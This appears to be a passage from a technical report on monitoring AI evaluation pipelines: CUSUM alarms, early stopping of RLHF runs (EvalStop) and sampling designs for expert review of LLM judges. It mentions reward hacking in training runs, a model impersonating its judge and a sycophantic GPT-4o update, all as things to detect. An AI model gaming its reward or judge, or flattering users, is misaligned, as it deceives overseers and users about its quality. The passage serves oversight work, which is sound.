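With 20 independent checks at a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The 20 checks could cover 20 topics in one week or one topic over 20 weeks. Lowering the rate for each check to 0.25% keeps that chance below 5%, but detecting the same rise from 15% to 20% then takes about 1,700 items per check instead of 900.

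For each of the 30 combinations of five scoring criteria and six topics, Li's monitor in effect places a series of bets that quality has fallen, and it raises an alarm if the stake grows 300-fold. If quality has not fallen, the bets are at best fair, so the chance of this ever happening is at most 1 in 300 for each combination. The chance of any false alarm across all 30 is therefore at most 10%, however long the monitor runs.

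Testing each week separately also wastes information, because several slightly high weeks in a row are more suspicious than one. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the excesses. In the form that *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS (2025)* uses, the running total is

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − μ₀ − δ)

where *x_t* is this week's measurement, *μ₀* is its usual value and *δ* is an allowance for ordinary variation. The total can't fall below zero, so a good month does not build up credit that would hide a later problem. When the total reaches a threshold *h*, the chart raises an alarm and starts again from zero.

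In this invented series, the usual gap is 5 points, its weekly standard deviation is 3, the allowance is 1.5 and the threshold is 12:

| Week | Gap | Gap minus 6.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 9 | +2.5 | 4 |
| 6 | 8 | +1.5 | 5.5 |
| 7 | 10 | +3.5 | 9 |
| 8 | 8 | +1.5 | 10.5 |
| 9 | 9 | +2.5 | 13 (alarm) |

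The chart raised an alarm in the sixth week of higher gaps, even though no single week's gap was more than two standard deviations above normal, which would have taken over 11 points.

Engineers describe such a chart by its average run length, the average time until it raises an alarm. This should be long when nothing has changed and short after a real change. If the weekly gaps are independent and normally distributed, a standard approximation gives these averages:

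| Threshold | Weeks to a false alarm | Weeks to detect a 3-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 120 | 6 |
| 12 | 340 | 8 |
| 15 | 940 | 10 |

A rule that looked at each week separately and gave false alarms at the same rate, once every 340 weeks, would take 25 weeks on average to detect the same rise. The two rules would detect a sudden jump of nine points about equally fast. The weekly standard deviation of 3 points would require about 220 answers a week judged by both tiers, if the tiers disagree on a fifth of them and the gap varies only because of sampling.

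CUSUM charts still need careful calibration. *KAISEN (2026)*, a tool that checks whether clinical risk models treat groups of patients fairly, tried thresholds of four, six and eight standard deviations on 48 simulated drifts, and no threshold caught every drift. The noisiest data got the highest threshold, in the group of patients where the drift was hardest to detect. *KAISEN* therefore recommends no default threshold. It advises users to decide in advance what time between false alarms is acceptable, and to calibrate on their own data. The detector that caught a new judge only 8% of the time in Li's test is closely related to CUSUM. It caught the same change 40% of the time on a second set of data.

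### The rival: watching downstream scores directly

A gap alarm has to do better than running a downstream evaluation at regular intervals. *EvalStop* uses such evaluations for companies that run many training jobs on shared computers. It stops a job after the score declines twice in a row and keeps the best saved version. In the main simulation, 80% of 200 jobs used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and about 60% of those developed reward hacking.

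| Rule | Precision | Hacking runs caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after two declines (*EvalStop*) | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Stop every RLHF run at a fixed point | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |

The fixed-point rule stops every RLHF run, yet its false-alarm rate is only 64.5%, probably because the rate also counts healthy jobs that used other training methods, which the rule never stops. Among healthy RLHF runs alone, its false-alarm rate must be 100%, compared with about 2% for *EvalStop*.

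The number of declines required has a large effect:

| Declines in a row | Jobs stopped | Computing spent after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127 | 19.4% |
| 2 | 93 | 26.9% |
| 3 | 57 | 32.8% |
| 4 | 2 | 34.6% |

Only about 92 runs were hacking, so at least 35 of the 127 stops after one decline were wrong. Requiring four declines made the rule almost useless. The hacking runs peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through training and were evaluated after every 15%, so few had enough evaluations left to show four declines.

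These results all come from simulated curves. In the simulator, hacking runs lose a clear 10–30% after their peak, and healthy runs keep improving apart from random noise, though a real healthy run might stall or dip for a while. When the noise in the evaluation scores was raised to a standard deviation of 0.12, precision fell to 81% and the share of hacking runs caught fell to 70%. Precision would also fall if hacking were rarer. When a fifth of RLHF runs were hacking, the false-positive rate was 2.4%. At that rate, if only 1% of all jobs were hacking, about 70% of stops would be wrong.

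In one real run, the medical experiment with a weak judge, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and fell at each of the next two evaluations. *EvalStop*'s rule would have stopped the run at step 300 and kept the step-200 model. To be worth adding, a gap alarm would have had to go off before step 300 at the same false-alarm rate.

In the simulation, evaluating after every 5% of training instead of every 15% raised the share of planned computing saved from 10% to 24%, but frequent evaluation is expensive. A team could instead run its benchmarks more often for a while when the gap between evaluator tiers rises, which would cost little if the alarm is false.

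### Disputed answers or a random sample

When expert reviews are limited, reviewing the answers on which cheaper judges disagree is a good way to find mistakes but a poor way to estimate how common they are. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels (2026)* argues that an extra judge may be worth calling on disputed items even if it isn't worth calling on every item.

Two cheap judges might mark 1,000 answers and disagree on 100 of them, with one judge wrong each time. They might agree on the other 900 but both be wrong about 45 of those. An expert who reviewed the 100 disputed answers would settle every dispute but find none of the 45 shared errors. Reviewing 100 answers at random instead would settle only about ten disputes, but it would uncover four or five shared errors, enough to suspect dozens more.

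When a new medical test and an established one disagree, researchers can run a third test on only the disputed samples. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that researchers typically advise against this because it gives biased estimates. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* describes a recent case of 86 disputed results. The third test agreed with the new system in 55 and with the established one in 31. The researchers did not use it to change any results, because it could also be wrong and had not been run on the undisputed samples.

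A mixed sample avoids the bias if the developer records how likely each answer was to be chosen. If experts review half of the 100 disputed answers and 50 of the 900 undisputed ones, each reviewed answer counts as two if it was disputed and as 18 if it was not. The weighted average then estimates the tier gap for all 1,000 answers. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree (2026)* uses this design, with 120 recorded tasks representing 2,160. Its annotators saw no automated verdicts, which might have influenced them. They disagreed with each other about at least one question on 62 of the 120 tasks, so reviewing difficult cases can require a further round of discussion.

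*Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline (2026)* examined a system that turns questions into database queries. It combined all 182 answers that one judge had flagged with 200 random answers that the judge had not flagged. Even this sample could not show which of two judges was better, because the 95% interval for the difference between their kappas ran from −0.20 to +0.28.

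To estimate the number of errors, it may be best to review mostly undisputed answers. In the example with 1,000 answers, suppose the developer wants to know how often the first judge is wrong, and that it is wrong in half of the disputes. The most precise estimate from 100 reviews would use about 80 on undisputed answers, because there are so many of them. Even then, the standard error would be only about a sixth smaller than with a simple random sample. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail (2026)* similarly reports that, on real data, concentrating on the judge's close calls had almost no advantage, because closeness explained only 2.5% of the variation in the judge's remaining errors. The paper recommends random sampling. *Metric Match (2026)* describes an alternative, choosing informative items more often and then reweighting them, but this helps only if researchers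 can predict which items will be informative.

Random reviews also have to continue after the alarm is in use. If experts see only disputed answers, a new error that all the cheap judges share can spread unnoticed. Schultzberg points out a similar problem when a team releases some changes based on offline evaluations alone. The team stops learning how those changes affect users, so if the evaluations later become misleading, the remaining A/B tests may not show it. Schultzberg recommends sending a random share of those changes to an A/B test anyway.

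A developer can vary the size of the random sample instead of its composition. One version of Li's monitor starts by sending 2% of items to the strong judge and sends more as evidence of a decline builds up, reaching 51% halfway to the alarm threshold. This cost 21–28% as much as having the strong judge score everything, but it took longer to detect problems and did no better than a fixed sampling rate on the faintest declines.

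### A graded response

Since one alarm rarely justifies an expensive response, a team can begin with a cheap check and continue only if the result points to a real fault. In the following invented example, the initial alarm has Abahana's precision, and a "real fault" is one in the chatbot itself:

| Step | Result | Chance of this result if the fault is real | Chance if the alarm is false | Chance of a real fault afterwards |
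|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | | | | 17% |
| Re-rate | A fresh random sample shows the same gap | 80% | 20% | 44% |
| Rescore anchor items | The evaluators have not changed | 90% | 60% | 55% |
| Extend testing | New tests show a decline | 70% | 7% | 92% |

Each step multiplies the odds of a real fault by the chance of seeing its result if the fault is real, divided by the chance of seeing it if there is no fault. The odds start at 1 to 5 after the alarm, and re-rating multiplies them by 4, giving 4 to 5, or a 44% chance of a real fault. A halt would cost $100,000 and avert a $150,000 loss if the fault is real, so it is worthwhile only if that chance is above 67%. The team should therefore wait for the new tests before pausing.

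This arithmetic assumes that the checks fail for different reasons. If the experts have become stricter, having them re-rate a new sample will reproduce the false alarm, so the team should rescore anchor items next. If the anchors show that the evaluators have changed, the chance of a fault in the chatbot drops back to 17%, and the team should correct the evaluators first. The check needs enough anchors, rescored often enough, to detect a change. When a new version of a judge scored slightly more generously, Li's method detected the change in 7% of runs with 50 anchors and one anchor rescored for every 20 ordinary items. It detected the change in all runs with 200 anchors and one rescored for every five ordinary items.

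Extended testing should cover the trait the disputed answers share, such as unnecessary goodbyes, as well as the usual benchmarks. A clean result is weaker evidence than it seems. In the example, 30% of real faults would pass the new tests, so a clean result would still leave a 28% chance of a fault, which is higher than the chance when the alarm first went off. OpenAI's offline evaluations also looked good for the GPT-4o update that turned out to be sycophantic.

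The size of the possible harm can change whether the team should investigate or pause first. If a fault could cause a loss of $1 million, halting would be worth the cost whenever the chance of a fault was above 10%, so the team should pause at the first alarm and investigate afterwards. It should also pause early if the problem could spread faster than the team can check for it. In one case, a model learned to impersonate its judge in about 90% of answers within the first third of training. A mistaken pause costs less if the team has saved a recent checkpoint, because it can resume the run from there.
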